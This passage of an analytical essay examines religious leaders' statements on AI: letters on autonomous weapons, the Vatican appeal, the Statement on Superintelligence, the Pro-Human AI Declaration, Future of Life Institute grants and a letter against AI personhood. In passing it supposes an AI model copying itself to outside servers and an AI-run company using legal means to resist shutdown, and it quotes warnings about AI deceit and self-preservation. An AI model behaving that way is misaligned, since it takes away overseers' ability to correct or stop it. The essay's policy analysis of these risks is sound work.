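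Axios, which received the letter first, called the signatories "20 religious leaders", but only seven have a clerical title: six rabbis and a Catholic monsignor. The others include the two heads of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, two leaders of the Buddhism & AI Initiative, two professors at the University of Notre Dame and the Future of Life Institute's liaison to religious groups. No signatory lists an affiliation with a Muslim organisation, and nobody signed as the head of a denomination. This makes the letter a mixed statement, or close to one. The signatories could not promise any committee chair a church's votes, but their view is popular. In *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco cites a poll in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment.

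One of the letter's warnings soon proved correct. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to rewrite the policy within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The day before, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced a bill, *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate committee included key parts of it in its annual defence bill, and Kelly's office (2026) says they turn the existing policy into law. That would address the complaint that a defence secretary can change the policy at will, but it would keep much of the wording the signatories found too vague.

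*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for human judgment over autonomous weapons but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Much of its language follows a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Reed had received the signatories' letter. Senator Coons's office (2026) explains that operators would have to be able to monitor a system, notice unintended behaviour and turn it off. This would let them stop a system that is already running, whereas the signatories had asked for a check beforehand.

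A bipartisan bill from July comes closest to the letter. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), for the first five years commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI, and missile defence would be exempt. The bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal attacks, but because of the "or", supervising a weapon without approving its individual strikes might be enough.

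There is little sign that the letter caused any of this, though its religious signatories can reasonably say that they asked early. The legislators were responding to the same dispute with Anthropic, and other groups were lobbying them. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight* publicised a second letter, from national security and AI figures, who could cite Vice President Vance's call for restrictions.

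### Twelve years of talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia said existing law already covers the weapons, JURIST reports. The conference compromised on two more years of drafting by government experts, which its Swiss president called a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that governments had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC 2026).

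The Swiss view has some merit. In 2014 the Vatican's envoy said the experts' mandate was "simply to discuss" the weapons, and now they have to write an instrument. Support among governments has also grown. Fortune (2018) counted 26 countries that endorsed a ban in July 2018, and Pax Christi International counted 90 that wanted binding rules at the time of the 2023 statement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the latest figure, which includes countries that are merely open to negotiating binding rules. The 2018 count used a stricter criterion, so the rise from 26 to 98 overstates the growth in support. Support also grew little after 2023.

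The campaign can also claim some credit for making "meaningful human control" a standard phrase in diplomacy. The religious groups' share of that credit is impossible to measure, since PAX counted more than fifty organisations in the campaign as early as 2014. In their first declaration, the religious groups asked for the weapons to be stopped before anyone used them, and they have not achieved this.

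### Could a machine be more careful than a soldier?

The best military argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they sometimes shoot at a movement in a doorway because waiting might kill them. A machine has no life to protect, so its commanders can program it to hold fire until the target is confirmed. It could compare data from several sensors and call off an attack when a child walks into view. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made similar arguments since before the campaign began. If such a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, more civilians would die under a law that required a person to decide.

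Campaigners first make a factual argument, that the weapons are unreliable. The April letter says that AI systems "falter in unfamiliar circumstances", and these are common on battlefields. A weapon that performs well on a test range may do badly against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. This is a good reason for caution today, but it weakens as the systems improve. The 2014 declaration says the weapons "will be unable" to distinguish combatants from civilians, a forecast about engineering that could turn out to be wrong.

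The second reply rests on principle. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) appeals to the Martens Clause, a rule of international law that protects people by "the principles of humanity and dictates of public conscience" where no specific law exists. On this view, governments have a legal duty to consider ethical objections however accurate a weapon is. Religious leaders add that a killing for which nobody bears guilt is wrong in itself. But if the machines really were better than people at sparing civilians, anyone who holds this view would have to accept that more civilians would die so that a person could make the decision. The interfaith texts don't address this case.

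The campaigners' stronger argument is that autonomous weapons would make war more frequent. A weapon that halves the civilian deaths in each attack saves no civilians overall if governments launch twice as many attacks because their own soldiers are safe. This argument appears in the 2014 and 2021 texts, and it holds even if the weapons are as precise as their makers hope. It is still a prediction, though, and it would not persuade a government defending itself against an invasion.

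### From weapons to AI as such

A few sentences in these texts go beyond weapons. The 2021 statement ends with a call for "firm limits on emerging technologies" that undermine the ties between people, a phrase that could cover almost anything. In 2023 the signatories call autonomous weapons a "grave threat to humanity", and the American signatories want Congress to act "before principles of human agency are lost". The Deseret News article asks religious people to take part in AI policy generally, though its examples are weapons and surveillance.

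These passages rate no higher on the scale than alluding to loss of control. The signatories make demands only about the use of force and don't mention superintelligence or human extinction.

The arguments against autonomous weapons don't transfer easily to superintelligence either. Religious opponents of these weapons mostly object that machines lack something, such as guilt, compassion or an understanding of what a life is worth. People who worry about superintelligence fear a machine with greater abilities than humans have, which would be no less dangerous if it understood human beings perfectly. The argument against delegating grave decisions to machines applies more readily, since a company that lets AI systems design their successors is also handing over such a decision, but none of the signatories applies it that way.

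Some signatories of the April letter must have thought about the risks of advanced AI. One of them, Brian Boyd, was the Future of Life Institute's liaison to religious groups. The institute organised a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018 and also campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The letter went to the committees that write the Pentagon's budget and rules, which have much more influence over weapons than over what AI companies build for non-military customers.

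## The 2025 appeal to Pope Leo XIV and the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

On 12 September 2025, a group of AI researchers and writers met at the Vatican to draft an appeal to Pope Leo XIV. Paolo Benanti, the friar who had presented the Hiroshima Addendum, assembled the group and led the discussion. The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, among the participants. In LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)*, one of the drafters recalls that the group had met online several times beforehand.

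The 2025 appeal *Fraternity in the age of AI* is addressed to Pope Leo XIV, "all Global Leaders" and "all People of Good Will".

### Eleven principles

The drafters did not sort their principles by kind of danger, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Principle | Main demand | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human life and dignity | Nobody may develop or use AI in ways that threaten life, dignity or fundamental rights | Either |
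| A tool, not an authority | The law must prohibit uncontrollable systems, and nobody may develop superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent | Advanced AI |
| Accountability | People and institutions stay liable, and AI gets no legal personhood | Mostly present harms |
| Life-and-death decisions | AI must never make them | Autonomous weapons and present harms |
| Safe and ethical development | Independent testing before deployment and throughout a system's life | Either |
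| Stewardship | No AI for domination, illegal wars, social scoring or unwarranted mass surveillance | Present harms |
| Responsible design | Independent evaluation, to avoid "unintentional and catastrophic effects" | Either |
| No AI monopoly | Nobody should monopolise the benefits | Present harms |
| No human devaluation | AI must not make humanity redundant or replaceable | Either |
| Ecological responsibility | Sustainable use of energy, water and rare minerals | Present harms |
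| No irresponsible competition | Companies and countries must avoid a race towards ever more powerful AI | Advanced AI |

Only two of the eleven are plainly about advanced AI, but one of them contains the strongest demand in the text. The drafters want the law to prohibit both "uncontrollable systems" and the "over-delegating" of decisions, which covers both meanings of human control. The company in the earlier example, whose model copied itself to outside servers, has built an uncontrollable system. A government that lets software sentence prisoners has delegated too much, even if it can switch the software off.

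The drafters then conclude that nobody should develop superintelligence yet, without stating the premise that nobody knows how to control such a system. They would lift the prohibition if scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and if there were "clear and broad public consent".

The drafters also ask for a binding international treaty that sets red lines and an independent oversight institution "with enforcement powers". The signatories of the Rome Call had asked for nothing similar. The drafters don't explain which governments would have to join or what the institution could do to a company that refused an inspection, and any real negotiation would probably stall on those points.

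The principle on life-and-death decisions covers policing, border control, healthcare and the courts as well as war. It applies only to decisions that AI systems "make", so a hospital could still let software rank patients for a transplant if a doctor made the decision, and an army could still use AI to suggest targets. The principle includes no exception for missile defence, though the interfaith campaigners of 2023 had been willing to allow one.

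The drafters want to deny AI legal personhood to preserve accountability. If an AI system could be a defendant, its developer might blame the system when something went wrong. The drafters therefore insist that AI systems remain "legal objects, never subjects", with liability staying with developers, vendors, users and governments.

The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the appeal, although Hinton and Bengio had both signed the 2023 warning about it. The appeal cites the international scientific report on AI safety for a list of serious risks that runs from lost jobs to mass surveillance, and the item closest to extinction is "threats to human welfare". It uses "catastrophic" once, and its examples are deception, delusion, addiction and loss of autonomy, which sound more like harms from a badly designed chatbot than the end of civilisation. On the scale, the appeal gets the highest grade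 for superintelligence, loss of control and autonomous weapons, but it only alludes to extinction.

### Who wrote the appeal

The drafters describe themselves as "an independent roundtable" of experts, technology leaders, thought leaders and scholars from different nations and faiths. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, by Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, lists the members of the working group, with Benanti as scientific coordinator. Members included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who has documented bias in the data used to train AI. The differences among the members may help explain why the text covers the treatment of data workers and the use of water as well as superintelligence.

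None of the drafters claims a mandate from a religious body, and the appeal neither mentions God nor cites scripture. Its only religious elements are Benanti's involvement, the place where the group wrote it, and its recipient, the pope. This makes it a mixed statement. It does not give the Vatican's position on superintelligence, because the group did not write on the pope's behalf.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

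Less than six weeks later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement for the public to sign. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that the institute later reposted, gives the full text.

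The drafters at the Vatican had used the same words about scientific consensus. Tegmark attended the workshop there, so the institute may have introduced the phrase or adopted it afterwards. The only real change is from public "consent" to "buy-in", which is vaguer.

The preamble, which explains why the organisers want a prohibition, lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction", according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. The Rome Call, the Hiroshima Addendum and the declarations on weapons had not mentioned extinction. However, the word appears in the preamble and not in the sentence that people signed, which demands only safety, control and public support.

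More than 800 people had signed the statement when it came out, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the number above 50,000. The institute's press release highlights Benanti, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim as religious signatories. All three are Christians, so the religious support the institute chose to publicize was hardly interfaith.

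None of the three could commit a church to the text. The press release calls Benanti "Papal AI Advisor", while the drafter in LeggeZero describes him as a former adviser to Pope Francis. His signature does not bind the pope under either description. Moore represents the Congress of Christian Leaders and also founded a public relations firm. Kim comes closest to having a constituency, since he leads the National Association of Evangelicals, to which many American evangelical denominations belong. But he signed as an individual, and his own comment is milder than the text. He warns against a race to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which could mean that he would accept a race that had them. Moore, by contrast, calls the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

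Moore's signature was the most politically interesting because he disagreed with a government he supports. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes him as one of President Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Transformer discloses that the institute donates to its publisher. The director of the White House science office had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering.

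Russell argues that the statement is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. His account of the logic is fair, since governments also forbid new drugs until someone has shown that they are safe. In practice, though, the requirement would act as a ban on a company until it could meet it, even if that took twenty years.

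A harder problem is identifying when the development of superintelligence begins. The institute defines superintelligence only by what it can do, so a company training a larger model can honestly say it is building a better programming assistant, and nobody can prove otherwise until the model exists. To enforce the prohibition, governments would need a limit that applies earlier, such as one on the computing power used in training or on particular designs. The October statement doesn't include one.

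The institute published a poll to show that the second condition, public support, was also far from satisfied. In it, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", a number he seems to have got from the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation. The 64% is the better figure, because a person can want some regulation and still want the race.

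### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next text was longer and more practical. A coalition of unions, conservative commentators, progressive groups and religious organisations finished it in New Orleans in January 2026, after several workshops. It has 33 principles under five headings, according to the 4 March press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Most of the principles deal with harms that already exist or are close, such as chatbots that exploit children, monopolies, addictive design and the misuse of personal data.

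The first heading, "Keeping Humans in Charge", contains the demands on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with the same two conditions. It also has three requirements that an engineer could work with:

- Powerful systems need an off-switch that lets human operators shut them down promptly.
- Nobody may design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist a shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
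- Highly autonomous systems need an independent review before development starts, unless it is obvious that people can control them.

The second demand partly solves the problem with the October statement, because an inspector can test today whether a model resists a shutdown without having to determine whether it is superintelligent. This demand is also the first in any of these texts aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. Companies already use AI systems in AI research, so they would dispute what counts as "autonomously."

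The declaration also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but with a different meaning from the one in the campaign against autonomous weapons, where a person had to understand and decide on each use of force. The declaration requires people to have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" a system, which is Baum and Laux's switch rather than their gate. A drone that chose its own targets under supervision might satisfy that requirement. The only weapons the declaration mentions are weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't mention extinction, though its preamble attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity.

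Religion appears in three places. In the preamble, the institute names faith as one of the human experiences that the race to replace people puts at risk. In the principles, the drafters list faith communities among the relationships that AI should not replace, and religious practice among the liberties it must not restrict.

The declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists about forty organisations, four of which seem to be religious: the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the Blessed Mother Family Foundation and Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint group. Moore and Kim endorsed the text as individuals, but Kim's association is not listed. An organisation's endorsement is worth more than a private signature because its officers must answer to members for it. But the commitment is light, since signatories "agree with the spirit"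 of the principles and can therefore disagree with any particular one.

### How the institute reached religious groups

The institute had begun to build religious contacts well before any of these texts. In May 2024 it published a Hindu author's essay on the risks and opportunities of AI, and by January 2025 it had added Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist essays. The Muslim author describes a positive future in which people and communities can still say no to AI in their infrastructure and institutions. The Buddhist author worries about attention and an effortless life. In July 2024 the institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held a workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, where Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers discussed how AI affects religious practice and how religious stories about the future relate to stories about AI.

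In October 2024 Tegmark went to the Vatican for a forum of people who build AI. He urged the Catholic Church to distinguish AI tools that help people from the pursuit of a "digital god" that people could lose control of. This distinction appears in nearly every later text connected to the institute.

The next meetings involved people with more authority over believers. In Abuja that November, the institute helped organise three days of talks between the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body. The two bodies agreed that religious leaders should take a lead in shaping the direction of AI in Nigeria, including through education and governance. Two national newspapers covered their communiqué. In Nairobi in July 2025, the All Africa Conference of Churches convened 25 bishops and archbishops for two days. Will Jones, who runs the institute's work with religions,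 led sessions on what the race to AGI could do to African culture and society.

Four days after the Vatican workshop, Russell was in Haridwar, a Hindu pilgrimage city in northern India, for a meeting hosted by the All World Gayatri Parivar, a Hindu movement, and the institute. The meeting was a preliminary to India's AI summit, and the speaker of the lower house of parliament attended. The last meeting on the institute's list took place in Salt Lake City in November 2025. Organized Intelligence, which the institute supports, ran it at the headquarters of the Latter-day Saints. One of the church's twelve apostles spoke, and Jones gave the welcome.

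The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* also offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000 each, up to $1.5 million in total. That is much less than the $8 million the institute was prepared to spend on an advertising campaign in early 2026, but it is a lot for a seminary or a small religious charity. Applicants had to name moral red lines. The institute said the choice was "obviously up to each group" and gave the Vatican appeal and an evangelical letter to President Trump as examples. It suggested eight themes, from lost work to religious liberty, one of which included loss of control and extinction.

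Sixteen projects won funding from the institute. Eleven are Christian, counting the Latter-day Saints, and the others include work by Islamic scholars in the Middle East and North Africa, a Hindu project in India and a Reform Jewish project. A network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries will draw up red lines for AI, and the Hindu project will write a consensus statement. More interfaith and single-faith texts on AI are therefore likely, and some will exist because the institute funded them.

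An earlier grant paid for a curriculum project that AI and Faith, a group that connects religious scholars with technologists, started in October 2025 with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a security think tank. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) explains that religious leaders are among the most trusted people in many communities but have little good teaching material on AI. The partners chose evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle for the pilot because these areas have large religious communities close to the technology industry.

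The finished course has five units for Christians and five for Muslims, each lasting one to two hours. AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* lists the local partners, including Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland, Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena and Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in Berkeley. The Christian version uses videos that approach ethical questions through scripture. In the last unit, participants decide what to do with what they have learned, and the authors expect members of the same group to reach different conclusions. In the launch announcement, the partners raise concerns about manipulation and AI's influence on beliefs but do not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

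### Whose concern is it?

An obvious objection is that a wealthy nonprofit with a fixed opinion on superintelligence is getting religious leaders to voice that opinion for it. Campaigners know that politicians who would ignore another warning from computer scientists may listen to a pastor. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that published the letter on AI weapons, says in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* that faith "really guides" some members of Congress, so religious leaders "have a real impact" on them.

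Good evidence supports part of the objection. The institute's condition for lifting the prohibition is nearly word for word the same as the Vatican appeal's. The request for proposals refers applicants to the institute's position on AI "to assess alignment". For multi-year projects, the institute pays only the first year up front, and later payments are at its discretion, so an applicant who wants second-year funding has a reason to choose red lines that the institute will like. Organized Intelligence received the institute's support and then endorsed its declaration.

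The institute's example, the letter to Trump, is the most revealing case, though it supports both sides. Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who heads an association of Hispanic Christian leaders, published it on 21 May 2025. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that representatives of the institute passed it to journalists, and the institute hosts the text on its website. The signatories want powerful AI tools but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Moore used the same sentence five months later to explain why he had signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

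But it would be strange for the institute to have written the rest of the letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), the signatories write that they "do not want to see the AI revolution slowing" and insist that America must win the AI race and that there is no alternative. The institute regards that race as the main source of the danger. Its staff may have supplied the sentence about uncontrollable machines, but Moore and Rodriguez evidently wrote, or at least insisted on, a letter that suited their own politics. The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed it.

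The grants also suggest that the recipients keep their own priorities. The words "extinction", "superintelligence" and "loss of control" don't appear in any of the sixteen project summaries, and only the network of 350 churches mentions the risks of advanced AI. The others write about children, the family, human dignity, pastoral training and "social AI". The summaries are short and the projects may cover more, but recipients trying to please a funder worried about superintelligence would surely have mentioned it.

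In reply to the objection, the institute says that about 84% of the world's population belongs to a traditional religion, while the people making the decisions about AI hold "extremely unrepresentative beliefs". On this view, the institute is consulting believers whom nobody had asked before. A writer in the Seventh-day Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI* similarly complains that theological perspectives "remain largely unheard" in the development and governance of AI.

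This is a good reason to ask believers what they think, but it doesn't show what they would answer. The Vatican made a similar mistake when it claimed that the Rome Call represented most of the world's people. The institute partly concedes the point by inviting applicants to survey religious opinion, which would be unnecessary if it already knew the result. The consultation is also less open when the organiser asks every applicant for prohibitions and offers its favourite one as a model.

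The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the exact wording of the prohibition, which probably came from the institute or scientists close to it, than to the signatories. Moore and Kim lead organisations that don't depend on the institute for their standing, and they accepted a disagreement with the White House. Most people who sign petitions adopt somebody else's wording because they agree with it. A better test of what religious leaders care about is what they write when someone other than the institute organises the signatures.

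### Clergy against legal personhood for AI

In December 2026, religious leaders signed a letter against treating AI systems as legal or moral persons. WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) reports more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders among the signatories. InfoVaticana's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026) reports almost 150 signatories, including technology executives. The list may have grown between the two reports.

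The Faith Family Technology Network organised the letter. It brings policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders together every week, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies helps run it. Grim (2026), in *Freedom of Religion or Belief (FoRB) in the AI age*, reports that its members include more than 130 experts from Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. The network has some connection to the Future of Life Institute's coalition, because Toscano's institute endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also rejects personhood for AI.

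The signatories have more religious authority than those of the superintelligence campaign. They include the Catholic archbishops of San Francisco and Denver, four other serving bishops and officials of the Catholic conferences in Missouri, Minnesota and California. Protestant, Jewish and Muslim leaders also signed, as did senior people from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, who would probably have found it much harder to sign a call to prohibit superintelligence.

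The signatories were responding to proposals, under debate in Delaware and Argentina, to give legal personality to companies run by AI systems. They reply that AI systems are artefacts, not living beings, and that having a personality doesn't make a model a person. InfoVaticana reports that they expect three harms from AI personhood. AI companies could escape responsibility for their products, romantic relationships with machines could become normal and damage family life, and people with mental disabilities would suffer if society came to equate intelligence with personhood.

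The first argument is the most practical. If an AI-run company injures someone and has no money, the victim may get nothing while the developer keeps its profits. The second is weaker, since people already fall in love with chatbots that have no legal status. The argument about disability is the most interesting philosophically, because it applies even to a machine cleverer than everyone. If intelligence made someone a person, a human being with a severe intellectual disability would count for less, and the signatories think that is obviously false. The argument doesn't apply to views that base personhood on something else, such as the capacity to suffer.

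The New Orleans declaration is more cautious than the letter on that question. It also rejects legal personhood, but adds that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", which makes sense only if a machine could deserve it.

InfoVaticana does not report loss of control among the signatories' reasons, although they could easily have used it. A company with legal personality can own servers, pay people and go to court. An AI system that ran such a company would have lawful ways to resist a shutdown, and staff who wanted to switch it off might first need a judge's permission. The drafters in New Orleans prohibited both personhood and resistance to shutdown, but under separate headings, and they didn't connect the two either.

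## The Jewish and Christian Joint Statement of October 2025

The Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, which Jewish and Christian leaders signed in Rome in October 2025, is the clearest case of religious leaders themselves adopting a red line on superintelligence. The American Security Foundation hosted the summit and organised the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute did not organise it, and the foundation's founder, Tyler Deaton, had a different main worry from the institute's. Deseret News (2025) reported that he called AI "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom" and pointed out that if a model could turn antisemitic without its designers knowing why, another could turn against Christians.

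About 40 religious leaders, academics and AI specialists met under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing a remark to a speaker without permission, so the press reports don't identify who proposed the sentence on superintelligence. Deseret News, whose photographer was at the signing, dates it to Wednesday 22 October, while Christian Daily gives the 23rd. If the earlier date is right, the leaders signed on the day the institute released its Statement on Superintelligence.

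Walter Kim, Johnnie Moore and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition signed the statement. Jewish signatories included Micah Goodman, a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem, and Rabbi David Bashevkin of 18Forty. Ryan Anderson, the Catholic president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, also signed. Deseret News wrote that the participants came from religions and organisations representing more than two billion people. Most of those people are Catholics, but the Catholic leaders the newspaper lists are a papal adviser and three academics, who could not make commitments on behalf of their church.

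### Co-creators and idols

The signatories believe that people bear the image of God. From this they derive human dignity and rights, a "capacity to co-create with the Divine", and a responsibility to look after humanity and the world. Co-creation makes building AI good in principle, and the responsibility sets limits on it.

Kim (2026), in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, gives the belief a political meaning. He writes that rulers in the ancient Near East claimed the image of God to justify their power, and that Genesis extended it to everyone, "slave and sovereign" alike. One could use this to argue for the red line. If everyone has a king's dignity, a few companies have no right to impose superintelligence on people who don't want it. Kim himself uses the idea to defend human dignity more generally.

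The signatories also appeal to the ban on idolatry. "Above all", they write, people must refuse to worship AI, "no matter its achievements". This argument applies better to superintelligence than to most technologies, since people might well defer to a machine that outperformed all of them. But the ban concerns how people regard AI, and a system that nobody worshipped could still escape human control, so this argument can't justify the red line by itself.

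### Five principles and a red line

Most of the text concerns AI that people already use. The signatories say that unreliable systems damage relationships, that authoritative ones displace human judgment, and that biased ones do the most harm to vulnerable people. They list five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, they want independent evaluation, systems that cite their sources and admit their limits, and safeguards against AI replacing spiritual authorities.

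The statement's long list of suggested measures also includes an international convention banning completely autonomous war, as Joseph Meaney reports in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *The Discipline of Algorethics*. This proposal earns the highest grade on the scale for autonomous weapons. Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos repeated the call in her article about the signing. Neither Meaney's account nor the extracts in Christian Daily mention human extinction.

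The sentence on superintelligence is separate from the five principles. The signatories call it "our collective moral red line", and the singular suggests they considered it their most serious prohibition. Most of the organisations that publicised the statement summarised it by its principles and so omitted this sentence. The National Association of Evangelicals, the Ethics and Public Policy Center and Meaney all leave it out, as does the library abstract. Christian Daily quotes it in full.

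Meaney's reason may have been his stated view that machines are "incapable of conscious thought" and that people who hope to create a self-aware life-form are deluded. Someone who believes this could easily dismiss superintelligence as part of the same delusion. But the signatories define superintelligence by what it can do, and a system doesn't have to be conscious to outperform people.

### Three clauses in six weeks

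The September appeal to the pope, the Joint Statement and the Statement on Superintelligence all make the development of superintelligence conditional on safety, control and public support, but they differ on who has to be satisfied that these conditions are met.

| Text | Rule | Who must agree that it is safe and controllable | What the public must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fraternity in the age of AI*, September 2025 | The law should not allow development | Scientists, by broad consensus | Give "clear and broad" consent |
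| Joint Statement, October 2025 | "We must not develop superintelligence" | "We" | Desire it |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition | Scientists, by broad consensus | Show "strong" buy-in |

The biggest change in the Joint Statement is that its condition for development no longer mentions scientists. Development must wait until "we" agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable and that the public wants it. The Joint Statement introduces this red line with the words "humans must agree", so "we" presumably means humanity. This gives ordinary people a say in whether superintelligence is safe, which they are poorly placed to judge. A survey can establish what people want, but not whether engineers can shut down a machine cleverer than they are. The Joint Statement also doesn't explain how humanity would record its agreement.

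The Joint Statement also requires more of the public, which must want superintelligence and not merely consent to it. Voters might consent only because they fear that a rival country would build it first, and that would not be enough.

The groups also word their safety conditions differently, probably by accident. The Jewish and Christian leaders want agreement that superintelligence "is safe", which strictly nobody can confirm before it exists. The other two groups want scientists to agree that development "will be done safely", which experts could forecast beforehand.

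The rule is softer than those in the other two texts. The leaders in Rome call it a moral line and don't say in the same sentence that governments should enforce it.

The Joint Statement then adds that AI can serve humanity "only by remaining a tool". Since it describes superintelligence as going "beyond tools", this sentence, taken literally, would permanently rule out superintelligence, however safe it was and however many people wanted it. The intended point is probably only that people must stay in charge, but the two sentences fit together badly.

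### What the resemblance proves

Several people helped write or signed more than one of the three texts. Paolo Benanti led the group that wrote the September appeal, spoke on the first day of the Rome summit and signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Moore and Kim signed both October texts. Kim's association also published a conversation with the institute's Max Tegmark, which it links to below its report on the summit.

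The wording is also close. In Rome, the leaders defined superintelligence as AI that can "outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, by Hardin, uses the same definition with only the grammar changed. Writers on AI risk have used similar definitions for years, so this match alone is weak evidence. Together with the three shared conditions and the shared people, it makes a common source very likely.

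It doesn't show that the institute wrote the clause. The institute kept the scientific consensus in both its October statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so its staff probably wouldn't have left it out here. Moore's letter to President Trump that May had also rejected smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control, although the institute helped to publicise that letter. Most likely, somebody who knew the September appeal rewrote its idea for a religious gathering.

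The borrowed wording also doesn't show how much the signatories cared about the subject. It was familiar to them, since participants had expressed "grave concerns" about a race to build AGI on the first day, according to another report in Deseret News (2025). Their later actions are better evidence of how much it mattered to them.

### The Athens summit

The American Security Foundation held its second summit in Athens on 26 May 2026, the day after the Vatican released Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. Church News (2026) reports that Greek Orthodox leaders joined the evangelicals, Catholics and Jews. Meredith Potter, the foundation's executive director, said the aim was to get AI developers to accurately reflect the positive impact of ethics and religion on the world.

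The participants reaffirmed the Joint Statement. In its account of Athens, the National Association of Evangelicals again lists the five principles and omits the red line. Kim now described the statement as "a shared moral vocabulary". In July he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that regulation "can be a guardrail, not a brake", although the clause he had signed is a brake, at least until its conditions are met.

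The participants reaffirmed a text that still contains the clause, so this was not a retraction. In March, Kim and Moore had also both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats the prohibition, but that declaration came from a coalition that the Future of Life Institute had brought together. The religious leaders' own follow-up to the Rome summit has concentrated on other subjects.

The main speech in Athens is a good example because the speaker, Elder Gerrit W. Gong, one of the twelve apostles of the Latter-day Saints, took advanced AI seriously. In *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*, Gong (2026) says AI may equal or surpass people at many cognitive tasks within two to five years. He notes that AI which writes its own code "recursively improves AI", and he lists deceit, self-preservation and a "will to power" among the tendencies developers must reduce. He also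 mentions the paper-clip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that pursues one trivial goal at everyone's expense.

Gong wants developers to give such systems good values, because "AI personas need reasons—not only rules". He doesn't ask anyone to stop building them. One of his design principles is to preserve the "human ability to pause", meaning a person's ability to hesitate before pressing a button, not a pause in development.

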